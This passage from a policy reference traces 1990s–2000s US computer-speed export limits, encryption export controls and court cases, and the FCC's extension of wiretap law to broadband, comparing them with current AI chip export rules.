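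That figure went out of date quickly. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, published in September 1999, counted 938 proposed exports under the notice system, or at least 11 a week since it began. The government let most of them proceed without a license. Commerce had completed only 104 of the 390 site checks due on computers shipped in fiscal year 1998. By August 1999 officials had approved 4,092 machines above 2,000 MTOPS for Tier 3 countries since the act became law, about 44 a week, and 141 of those had needed a license. This is drift in the sense used earlier, because the 2,000 MTOPS limit stayed the same while ordinary office servers grew past it.

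### The limits beside desktop processors

The table compares each license limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China with a fast processor of the time. The processor scores for 1992 to 1996 are upper bounds because they are calculated at the Pentium III's 2.33 MTOPS per megahertz, and older chips did less work per cycle.

| Limit announced | License needed above (MTOPS) | Processor of the time (MTOPS) | Limit divided by processor |
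|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Intel 486, 66 MHz: under 160 | over 1.2 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Pentium, 100 MHz: under 240 | over 6 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Pentium, 166 MHz: under 390 | about 18 or more |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Pentium III, 733 MHz: 1,710 | 7 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | AMD Athlon, 750 MHz: 2,282 | 9 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000 to 4,000 | 7 to 9 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | New chip expected in late 2000: 6,100 | 14 |
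| January 2002 | 190,000 | Itanium, a server chip: 6,500 | 29 |

After 1992 no desktop processor came near the license limit for civilian buyers, but the notice requirement reached home computers because its threshold stayed at 2,000 MTOPS until January 2000. By October 1999 a 733 MHz Pentium III was within 15% of that threshold, and a computer with two of them was well over it. Congress shortened the six-month wait for new limits to 60 days in October 2000, after chip makers had shown that a limit could be of little use by the time it took effect.

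### The Power Mac G4

Apple launched the Power Mac G4 at the end of August 1999. Its slowest model had a 400 MHz processor that scored 2,469 MTOPS, so every version exceeded the notice limit. Apple used this in an advertisement, which Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* transcribes. The narrator said that the US government had "classified" a personal computer "as a weapon" for the first time, and that Pentium PCs were harmless.

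The 1998 rule let Apple sell the 400 MHz Power Mac G4 to civilians in the 50 countries where, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*, the Pentagon had banned it. Apple first had to give notice and wait up to 10 days, and it needed a license only if an agency objected or the buyer was military. The Commerce Department ran the system, and the Defense Department was one of several reviewers. The government did treat the G4 as a high performance computer, so "supercomputer" was a fair word for its legal status. Calling it a "weapon" was marketing, since these controls covered civilian goods with possible military uses.

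The rules were still a burden for a product that shops sold one at a time. A dealer in Delhi could not simply sell a G4 off the shelf if the exporter had to name each end user, and by law an American official was supposed to inspect the machine in person. BIS's license exception for the RTX 4090 causes much the same difficulty.

President Clinton had already announced in July 1999 that the notice limit would rise to 6,500 MTOPS. The G4 stayed above the old limit for about five months only because the 1998 act made him wait before raising it. Congress had wanted time to examine how each relaxation would affect security, but in this case the delay mainly let Apple use the limit in its advertising.

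### The PlayStation 2

In spring 2000 Japan's trade ministry required Sony to obtain permits to export the PlayStation 2. The ministry first acted in March because of the console's encryption technology, and in April it added that parts of the console could be used in weapons, according to Hong (2000). Japanese law required a license for exports of such goods worth more than $472, so any shipment of two or more consoles needed one. Computing speed does not seem to have been the legal test.

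The license requirement was less alarming than the Los Angeles Times headline *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* suggests. Breaking the law could bring five years in prison, but Sony expected to get its permit and said the same law had covered other Sony products. A Sony official quoted by Widescreen Review said the controls would have little effect on the company's plans. Within days of the April reports, the ministry simplified the procedure. The trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, explained that the console was "after all, a general-purpose product", according to DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?*.

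Officials in both countries corrected the problem, and neither country imposed a general export ban on a consumer product. But the Japanese ministry could act within days because no statute set its procedure.

### Whether the limits worked

The administration based its 1996 relaxation mainly on a 1995 Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control worldwide and that those up to 7,000 would be by 1997. GAO found no empirical evidence for this conclusion. American firms and their subsidiaries dominated the market, Japan and Germany had similar controls, and the machines that China, India and Russia built themselves reached about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS. Controls could therefore still limit those countries' access to faster computers in 1998.

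GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because anyone could link ordinary, uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Builders had reached about 70,000 MTOPS this way, two and a half times the limit of 28,000 at the time. Linking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost. India, a Tier 3 country, had such a cluster at a research center in Bangalore.

That verdict was probably too sweeping. Clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading parallel machines, and some military problems are hard to divide among many computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) cites an October 2001 Defense Department analysis that concluded that a cluster did not match a single fast machine. GAO also objected that raising the limit to 190,000 would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build.

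GAO also found that officials had based the new limits on what the industry expected to sell soon. In 1999 the administration had told Congress that no safe speed existed, because weapons designers used computers of every level, so it based the limits on which computers it could no longer control. For the 190,000 limit, it relied on manufacturers' forecasts that 10 companies would soon be selling servers with 32 Itanium processors. When GAO asked the companies in May 2002, only Unisys was making one. A limit that rises with sales avoids most overreach, but an industry that supplies the sales forecasts can get the limit raised faster than the technology improves.

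Site inspectors could confirm where a computer was but not what it was doing, a weakness that the Chip Security Act would share. Laboratory officials thought a computer's use was easy to conceal. China refused inspections until 1998. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by January 2002 Commerce had a backlog of about 700 checks. Some of these were for computers no longer fast enough to need control, so the outdated speed threshold also took up inspectors' time.

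Nobody established how far the limits slowed any country's weapons programs. GAO recommended in 1998 that the Defense Department find out, and reported in 2000 that the department had not done so. An Energy Department study concluded that fast computers could help China's nuclear program most, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests, while a new nuclear state could design simple weapons on personal computers. The economic harm is equally uncertain. China bought about 3% of American exports of computers and components in 2004, but the limits had been raised so far by then that this figure is little evidence of the harm done by the earlier ones.

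### From MTOPS to TPP

In January 2001 President Clinton said he favored ending the controls on fast computers but that the 1998 act obliged him to keep them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions. By then MTOPS, the measure of speed used in the controls, had few defenders. Experts told GAO that it ignored how fast a processor could reach its memory and exchange data with other processors, and that it could misjudge a machine's performance by a factor of two. Some suggested tying the limit to sales of mass-produced chips so that it would adjust automatically.

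In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls voluntarily, agreed on a replacement called adjusted peak performance (APP). The United States adopted it in 2006. APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, and weights each processor by type:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + ...

R is a processor's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The new measure, APP, suited scientific supercomputers, but it leaves out calculations with shorter numbers, which AI systems mostly use. BIS therefore needed another measure for AI chips in 2022.

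TPP, the measure BIS chose, is closer to MTOPS than to APP. TPP and MTOPS both measure theoretical peak performance, and both include operations on short numbers but give more weight to those on longer ones. A 16-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 64-bit one under TPP and counted half as much under MTOPS. Neither score includes memory speed, which BIS now limits separately.

The 1990s rules differ most from today's in what they cover. MTOPS limits applied mainly to complete computers, and buyers in China could import most of the parts for a cluster. TPP and the density test apply to the chip, so the newer rules are harder to evade by clustering. The MTOPS rules also had no exemption for consumer products. Apple had to give notice for a home computer because of its speed alone, whereas a gaming card today needs at least 4,800 TPP to fall under the chip controls.

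Presidents raised the MTOPS limit seven times between 1994 and 2002, nearly a thousandfold, because they saw little point in controlling computers that anyone could buy. BIS, by contrast, has kept its limit at 4,800 since 2022 because it wants China's access to stay behind as other countries' chips improve. The BIS limit is therefore more likely to come to cover consumer products than the MTOPS limit was, which took an act of Congress to keep fixed.

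The AI OVERWATCH Act would bring back part of the 1998 design by writing limits on computing speed into law, but it excludes gaming hardware, which should keep it from restricting consumer computers as the 1990s limits did with Apple's Power Mac G4.

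## Export controls on cryptography

While the Commerce Department restricted computer exports by speed, the State Department controlled encryption under the stricter rules for weapons. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the mid-1990s the weapons rules applied to web browsers, email programs and a law professor's course website.

### How a browser became a munition

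For most of its history, cryptography was used mainly by governments and armies. The United States put encryption on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and radar, and exporters needed a State Department license. *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, reprints the entry, which covered systems, equipment and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". The entry for body armor covered only armor designed, modified or equipped for military use. The encryption entry had no such limit, so a product counted as military because of what it could do, regardless of who made or bought it.

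The missing qualifier mattered little while few people outside government encrypted anything. But in the mid-1970s the government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method for civilian use, and in the 1990s software companies began to build encryption into programs that anyone could buy. A browser that protected a credit card number could keep information secret, so it fit the definition even though nobody had rewritten the list to cover it.

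Officials narrowed the rule by moving some products, such as machines for bank transactions and software that only checked a user's identity, to the Commerce Department's lighter controls. But they had a security reason to keep the rest. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) quotes a State Department official who said that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for "foreign intelligence targets" to hide information from the United States. A foreign army can hide its messages with a commercial program as well as with a military one, so controlling civilian products served the rule's original aim. Whether the rule overreached therefore depends on the burdens it imposed and how much it achieved.

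### Weak versions for export

The strength of an encryption method depends partly on the length of its key. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and an eavesdropper can try them all. From 1992 companies could easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. By 1996 someone had broken such a message in about a week on a single workstation, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a committee of 16 experts. DES has 56-bit keys, which take

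2^56 / 2^40 = 2^16 = 65,536

times as long to search, so the same workstation would have needed about 1,250 years.

The export limit also weakened software inside the United States, where no law restricted encryption. Netscape made a browser with strong encryption for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else, but many companies preferred to sell one weak version everywhere. The council found that this left Americans with fewer strongly encrypted products to choose from.

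The 40-bit limit stayed the same while computers got faster. The council estimated that searching for a key became about 1,000 times easier every 15 years, so the encryption that companies could freely export protected its users less each year.

### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether he had exported a munition without a license, and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

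The export rules did not mention the internet when Zimmermann released PGP. Officials treated putting a program online as exporting it, in his case and others. The Ninth Circuit mentions one person whom the authorities found in violation for posting an encryption program, and a professor who censored his own work for fear of the rules. This was reinterpretation in the sense used earlier, though a fairly natural one, since people abroad can download a file from a public server.

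PGP also showed how little the rule could do to control software. Printed source code, the text of a program as programmers write it, was exempt. Zimmermann's company later published PGP's code as books and legally shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different way to keep access to encrypted messages. The Clipper chip, which critics of compute rules often cite as a warning, would encrypt telephone calls with 80-bit keys but leave a way in for the police. It worked in four steps:

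1. The chip encrypted each call with a new key.
2. It sent a copy of that key along with the call, locked with a second key unique to the chip.
3. Two government agencies each held half of the second key.
4. Police with a court order collected both halves, unlocked the call's key and listened.

This arrangement is called key escrow. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could send a forged version of the locked copy that the other phone would accept but the police could not use. Few private customers wanted the chip. The National Research Council listed the Clipper standard among those that both sellers and users had opposed. It also objected to secret encryption methods like Clipper's, because outside experts cannot test them and software makers cannot use them without revealing them.

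No law required anyone to buy Clipper. But the government controlled export licenses and began to offer easier exports to companies that adopted escrow. The export controls had existed to help intelligence agencies read foreign messages, and officials were now using them to get American companies to build products whose messages American police could read. This is reuse, in the sense used in this reference, and the clearest case of scope creep in the history of encryption rules.

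### What the National Research Council found

Congress requested the National Research Council's study, which appeared in May 1996. The 13 of 16 committee members who had security clearances concluded that the public could debate encryption policy without classified information. This undercut the argument that outsiders would agree with the government if they knew what it knew.

The committee judged that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Its main recommendations were that no law should bar any form of encryption inside the United States, and that the government should relax export controls but not abolish them. Under its proposal, products with 56-bit DES would be easy to export, and the limit would rise as technology improved.

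The council's evidence on the controls was mixed. They had been "reasonably effective" at containing American hardware, but software crossed borders more easily, and no control could contain the underlying knowledge. Licensing decisions could take months or years, while customers closed deals in days or weeks. The council warned that foreign companies might fill the gap with stronger products. American firms would then lose sales, and American intelligence agencies would lose their familiarity with the products foreigners used. This had not yet happened in 1996, when American software still dominated foreign markets.

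The committee did not always side with the software industry. It wanted exporters to give the government their source code and technical help under nondisclosure agreements, and it saw the remaining controls as a way to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies. It also overestimated DES, expecting it to be good enough for most purposes for another decade. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for about $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

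### The move to Commerce, and the opening of 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton transferred control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export 56-bit products, as the council had advised, but only for two years and only if they committed to developing key recovery, a later name for arrangements like escrow.

Encryption was no longer legally a munition, but Commerce's new rules restricted publication more explicitly than the old ones had. According to the Ninth Circuit, Commerce defined the export of encryption software to include posting it on an internet site that foreigners could reach, unless the publisher took precautions to keep them out. It also withheld exceptions that applied to other software, including those for software that was publicly available, came from basic research or was already on sale abroad.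 The written rules therefore became broader, although they mostly codified existing official practice.

In September 1997 the House intelligence committee went beyond export controls and approved a version of an encryption bill that would have required new encryption products sold inside the United States to give the authorities access to encrypted data. The full House never voted on it, and by 1999 more than half of the House's members had signed on to a bill to lift controls on most encryption exports.

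| Date | What companies could export easily | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit mass-market software | Quick government review |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products, for two years | Commitment to develop key recovery |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products; stronger ones for banks, insurers, health care and online shops | One review, no key recovery |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, to nearly every country | One review |

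The 2000 rule also let people publish encryption source code online if they told the government where it was posted. The Clinton administration had given up its push for key recovery and did not revive it.

### Three lawsuits over source code

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several encryption methods. The department said he could. He then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition.

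Karn sued, and in March 1996 Judge Charles Richey ruled against him. Richey held that the arms export statute barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List, but he did consider Karn's free speech claim under the First Amendment. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code. He found that the government was restricting the diskette because of what the code could do on a computer, regardless of the ideas it expressed, so the rule had to pass only a moderately demanding test. Karn pointed out that foreigners could already get the code from the internet, but Richey refused to weigh this because the harm from exports was for the President to judge. He also thought it rational to treat a book and a diskette differently, since Karn conceded that scanning or typing in the printed code took more time and effort than using the diskette.

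Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle partly to mock the export rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions condense data into a short value, and Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption method. Its source code fills fewer than four pages. The State Department told him that he needed a license to publish the code, a description of it in English and his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

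In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a license to export the code was therefore a prior restraint on speech. American courts allow such restraints only under strict safeguards, and the export rules had almost none. Officials could refuse a license on broad grounds of national security, an application that went to the President had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive. Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting, thought the code was mainly a tool, because most people who want an encryption program want to use it rather than discuss it.

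According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion later that year so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The 2000 rule came out before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 because the government was no longer threatening Bernstein.

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried about admitting foreign students to the class. The Commerce Department ruled that four of his five programs needed a license. He could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook, but not an electronic copy containing the same programs.

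In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the export controls. The judges wrote that national security could still justify the controls, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. Because the rules had changed that January, they sent the case back for reconsideration. Camp reports in *Code as Speech* that an appeals court had already returned Karn's case for the same reason.

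No court ever issued a final ruling against the controls, and the lawsuits cannot have decided the outcome alone. The 1998 relaxation came before either appeals court had ruled for a publisher, and industry had lobbied for it for years. But the White House announced a much larger relaxation in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999) had predicted that the ruling, if it stood, would force the administration and Congress to rethink their whole approach. Most plausibly, commercial pressure loosened the controls on products, and the lawsuits won the special treatment of published source code, which had no comparably large industry lobby. Karn's case contributed least, though it gave critics the absurd example of the book and the diskette.

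The cases matter to compute rules mainly where those rules affect publication. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published model weights, whereas the 1996 encryption rule did not exempt published software. If a later rule restricted publishing weights, a challenger could cite Junger, but the argument would be harder. The judges protected source code because programmers read it, and people don't read a model's billions of weights.

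### FREAK and Logjam

The weak export versions outlasted the rules that produced them. In the 1990s the protocol that secures web connections, now called TLS, included export options so that American and foreign computers could agree on a legal level of strength. These options limited the keys that set up a connection to 512 bits. To be secure, such keys must be far longer than the ones that encrypt the message, and by 2015 a 512-bit key was easy to break.

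Researchers announced the first attack, FREAK, in March 2015. An attacker between a browser and a website asked the site for export encryption, although the browser had not requested it. A bug made many browsers accept the resulting weak key. Researchers quoted in Dark Reading's *FREAK Out* said that an attacker could break the key in under 12 hours for $50 on rented Amazon servers. The National Security Agency's website was among those that accepted export encryption.

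Logjam, which researchers disclosed that May, exploited a flaw in the protocol rather than a browser bug. The signed part of the server's reply did not show which type of encryption the server had chosen, so an attacker could pass off an export reply as a normal one. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes a week of computing on each of the two prime numbers that 92% of the vulnerable popular sites shared. After that, breaking a connection took about 70 seconds.

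The table shows the share of servers that still accepted export encryption when researchers disclosed each attack. The FREAK figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), and the Logjam figures come from the 2019 paper and the discoverers' summary (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015).

| Servers | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
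| Secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% or 4.9% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | Not reported |
| Mail servers, by type | Not reported | 8.4% to 14.8% |

Adrian and colleagues give both figures for trusted servers vulnerable to Logjam in different parts of their paper. The scans measured exposure, so they are not evidence that anyone stole data this way. Operators fixed many of the servers quickly, and Durumeric and colleagues later found that the share of trusted servers vulnerable to FREAK had fallen to 6.5%.

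The government had stopped requiring weak encryption 15 years before FREAK was disclosed. Software makers and server operators left it switched on so that old programs could still connect, and browser makers wrote the bug that FREAK used. They share the blame, but the weak option would not have existed without the export rules. Americans suffered from it as much as the foreigners the rules targeted. A slower chip such as the H20 does not make anyone's data easier to steal. Mandatory tracking software on chips would be a closer parallel, since it would put extra code on machines that stay in use for years.

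### What the United States still controls

In 2026 encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list, but most products face few requirements. A company can usually classify its own app with strong encryption and sell it almost anywhere, though it sometimes has to file an annual report with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Since 2021 people who publish encryption source code online have not had to notify BIS unless the encryption method is nonstandard. BIS reviews some network equipment, custom products and code-breaking tools more closely, and some sales to foreign governments need a license. The Munitions List now covers only encryption for military or intelligence use, a limit like the one its body armor entry had decades earlier.

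This case is strong evidence that a broad definition can cover ordinary products without any new decision to regulate them. It also shows officials using a control for a second purpose and some members of Congress trying to extend it to domestic use. It is weaker evidence that such rules keep growing, because the legal limits on key length were repeatedly loosened and never tightened from 1992 on, and the attempt to require key recovery domestically failed. Encryption also had advantages in resisting regulation that chips lack, since anyone could copy PGP for free and the industry had public opinion and the First Amendment on its side.

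The AI chip rules start from a narrower definition, which leaves out most gaming cards. But a card as fast as the RTX 4090 is treated roughly as a browser was in 1995, as a consumer product that needs special permission for export because of what it can do.

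## The extension of US wiretap law to the internet

Encryption rules covered web browsers because the Munitions List had a broad definition from the start, but US wiretap law came to cover the internet only later. Congress included a clause in the law that let an agency add new technologies. Almost eleven years later, the agency used the clause to cover internet providers, although a House committee had said the law would not apply to them.

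### What phone companies had to build

Police once tapped a telephone by finding the copper wires that ran to the suspect's home. Digital switches and mobile phones made this harder, and in October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The act gave police no new power to listen, since that power comes from laws of 1968 and 1978. It requires telecommunications carriers to build their networks so that a wiretap will work when police arrive with a court order. A carrier must be able to:

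- intercept a particular subscriber's communications
- identify the origin and destination of that subscriber's calls, where it can reasonably do so
- deliver both to the government
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's communications and the secrecy of the wiretap

Congress limited these duties. Police may not require or forbid a particular network design, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard complies with the act. A carrier also doesn't have to decrypt what its customers encrypt, unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key.

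The act does not apply to companies "insofar as" they provide "information services", which it defines as offering the ability to store, retrieve, process or otherwise handle information "via telecommunications". It gives electronic messaging as an example. The House committee's report on the bill stated that email providers, online services and "Internet service providers are not subject to CALEA". But the report also said that the act would cover the transmission of an email, though not its storage. In 1994 most home users dialed in to the internet over a telephone line, so the phone company already had to be able to tap the line that carried their email. The report did not address what would happen when a different kind of line replaced the telephone line.

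### The replacement clause

By 2004 many households had moved from dial-up to broadband, and some made their calls over the internet. On March 10, 2004, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the rules under CALEA, to declare that the act covered broadband and internet calling. They argued that providers who had not built in a way to intercept traffic were compromising police surveillance. The FCC declined to rule immediately and asked for public comments, which totaled thousands of pages.

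The FCC's authority came from a clause it had never used. The clause lets it treat a company as a telecommunications carrier if the company provides switching or transmission, its service is "a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service", and covering it is in the public interest. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) explains how the agency interpreted each part.

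Some commenters argued that "switching" meant only the telephone switches that Congress knew in 1994. The FCC decided that the term included internet routers, because otherwise the clause could never cover the newer technologies it was meant for.

The dispute over "replacement" mattered more. Opponents thought the clause applied only if many people had given up telephone service for the new service. The FCC instead asked whether a service replaced a significant function of an individual subscriber's telephone line. It found that telephone lines had two such functions in 1994, making calls and connecting to other services such as the internet. Broadband replaced the dial-up connection, so it met the test even if nobody used it to make a call.

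The FCC reasoned that covering every broadband provider would serve the public interest because it would give none an advantage and would stop criminals from moving to services police could not tap. It also noted that companies had built more broadband in the year after it announced its tentative conclusion, which weakened the argument that the rule would hold the industry back.

The order gave providers 18 months to comply, until May 14, 2007, and in 2006 the FCC also required progress reports, according to its *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006). Small carriers had asked to be exempted, and the statute lets the FCC exempt whole classes of carrier after consulting the Attorney General, according to FindLaw's *47 U.S.C. § 1001*. The order did not exempt small carriers, so a small rural wireless provider had the same basic duties as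 Verizon.

Among internet calling services, the FCC covered "interconnected" ones, whose users can both call ordinary telephones and receive calls from them. It had first proposed to distinguish "managed" from "non-managed" services but concluded that nobody could administer the distinction.

| Service | Covered after 2005? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband connection | Yes | It replaces the dial-up line |
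| Internet calls linked both ways to the phone network | Yes, even when both callers use the internet | They replace the telephone |
| Internet calls without that link | No | The FCC limited its finding to interconnected services |
| Email storage, web hosting | No | They are information services |
| Wi-Fi in a café or hotel | No, but its broadband supplier is | The café buys its connection from a covered company |
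| Home routers and cordless phones | No | They resemble private networks |
| Internal network of a university or company | No, but the link to the internet is | The statute excludes private networks |

### The case in the court of appeals

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, challenged the order together with technology companies and civil liberties groups. They pointed out that the FCC had classified broadband over cable as an "information service" under general telecommunications law in 2002, and that the Supreme Court had upheld the decision in 2005. CALEA defines the term in almost the same words. The FCC released its CALEA order in September 2005, on the same day as an order that put broadband over telephone lines in the same category. The classification spared broadband companies much of the regulation that applied to telephone service, and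 under CALEA it would also have spared them from having to build in wiretap capability.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Judge David Sentelle gave two textual reasons for reading CALEA differently from general telecommunications law. The general law has no replacement clause, and it excludes information services entirely, whereas CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as" they provide them. CALEA could therefore cover a broadband service's transmission of data but not other parts of the service, such as email storage. Sentelle added that Congress had passed CALEA to help police and the general law to reduce regulation.

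He did not claim this was the best reading. Under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts then had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if another was better.

Judge Harry Edwards, dissenting, called the FCC's theory "utter gobbledygook". An information service by definition reaches its users "via telecommunications". He argued that if CALEA covers the telecommunications part of every such service, its exclusion for information services covers nothing. He compared the order to classing movie theaters as radio broadcasters to regulate indecency, and thought the FCC should have asked Congress for a new law. Critics of BIS's remote-access rule make a similar point about the agency's 2018 statute. But Edwards agreed that the replacement clause could cover internet calls, because they do exactly what a telephone does.

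The dissenting judge's argument that the order left the exclusion covering nothing goes too far, since the order gave police no access to email storage or web hosting. His objection that the FCC had given the same words different meanings was stronger. The House report supports both sides, because it states that the act excludes internet service providers but covers the transmission of email. Senator Patrick Leahy, the act's main sponsor, sided with the dissent. According to Yost, he complained that the court had stretched a law written for "the telephone system of 1994 to cover the Internet of 2006".

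Universities had feared that they would have to rebuild their campus networks, at a cost of $7 billion by one estimate. But CALEA separately excludes private networks, and the FCC had confirmed in a footnote that the law did not cover networks that only let members communicate with each other or use shared libraries. The law did cover whoever provides the facilities that "support" a private network's connection to the internet, and the universities worried that the FCC might later use that word to regulate a whole campus. The court refused to consider this, holding that they could sue if the FCC ever tried. People who fear that a rule will be extended usually can't challenge the extension in court until it happens, so before then they have to persuade legislators to prevent it.

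Challengers including the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Sun Microsystems asked the full court to rehear the case in a *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2006), but the ruling stood. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference but left in place earlier decisions that relied on it. The 2005 extension therefore survives, but judges reviewing a similar one today would decide for themselves what "information services" means. The FCC would still have some discretion under the replacement clause, because Congress expressly left that finding to the agency.

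### Where the extension stopped

The FCC never applied the replacement clause to messaging apps, social networks or calling programs without a link to the phone network. Police could still serve wiretap orders on the companies behind them, but the companies didn't have to prepare for them. Some had little to hand over because calls in a peer-to-peer program, as Skype then was, could pass directly between users' computers instead of through a central switch. Tapping the broadband line was also becoming less useful because more of its traffic was encrypted.

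The FBI called this problem "going dark". In September 2010 newspapers reported that officials wanted a law requiring every communications service, including encrypted email, Facebook and Skype, to be able to carry out a wiretap order. The FBI's general counsel, Valerie Caproni, described the growing problem to a House subcommittee the following February. By 2013 officials had replaced the design requirement in their proposal with fines for companies that failed to comply with an order, and unpaid fines would double daily after 90 days. This version would have spared most start-ups, since police would not have had wiretap orders for them.

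In May 2013 a group of 20 computer security experts warned that building wiretapping capabilities into products would make them easier to attack. A month later, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, began to reveal how much data the agency collected. The White House never sent Congress a bill to extend wiretap law to the internet.

Snowden's disclosures and industry opposition explain much of this outcome, but the wording of the 1994 act also contributed. Regulators could apply a functional test, such as whether a service replaces a substantial part of telephone service, to a cable modem. The act names "electronic messaging services" among the information services, however, so officials who wanted to cover them sought a new law. The June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act contains both kinds of wording. A future Commerce Department could interpret its "substantially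 similar" clause broadly, but would find it much harder to get around the exclusion of anything not designed or marketed for data centers.

The 2005 order was also a better-justified extension than it appears from the House report alone. It served Congress's stated purpose of preserving wiretaps as technology changed. But that purpose was broad enough to cover almost any communications service, so the law's limits had to come mostly from its exclusions.

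### Interception systems as targets

CALEA raises a separate problem even if it applies only to telephone companies, because intruders can misuse a network's built-in means of listening.

Around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004, intruders planted software in Vodafone Greece's telephone switches to exploit the lawful wiretap functions that Ericsson, the manufacturer, had included. Vodafone had not bought the separate program for managing and logging such wiretaps, so the intruders could activate the functions without leaving a trace there. They copied the calls of more than 100 people, including Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and several ministers, to a set of prepaid phones. Vodafone learned of the software in March 2005, after Ericsson had investigated a fault in the delivery of text messages. Nobody has been convicted.

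The intruders had to write complicated software to hide themselves, but the switches already contained the wiretap functions needed to copy calls, although Vodafone was not using them. As with the browsers of the 1990s, a feature that some governments required also reached customers elsewhere.

The largest recent case involves Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government. The group broke into at least eight American communications companies, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). Jacobs, in *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty*, reports a later count of more than 200. The hackers reportedly targeted the communications of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign (Federal News Network, *FCC to vote on reversing cyber rules adopted after Salt Typhoon hack*,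 2025).

In October 2024 newspapers reported that the hackers had reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. Critics of such systems took this as proof that access built for the police would also be used by spies. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave a narrower confirmation the next month. They announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people in government and politics, and copied some information subject to court orders.

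No published evidence shows that the hackers got in through wiretap systems. The FCC attributes the break-ins to publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and Federal News Network quotes a CISA advisory about the hackers' focus on routers. The hackers would probably have entered these networks even if CALEA had never existed. But the wiretap systems made the break-ins more damaging, because information about police wiretaps is much more valuable to hackers than ordinary call records. It can show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI has found.

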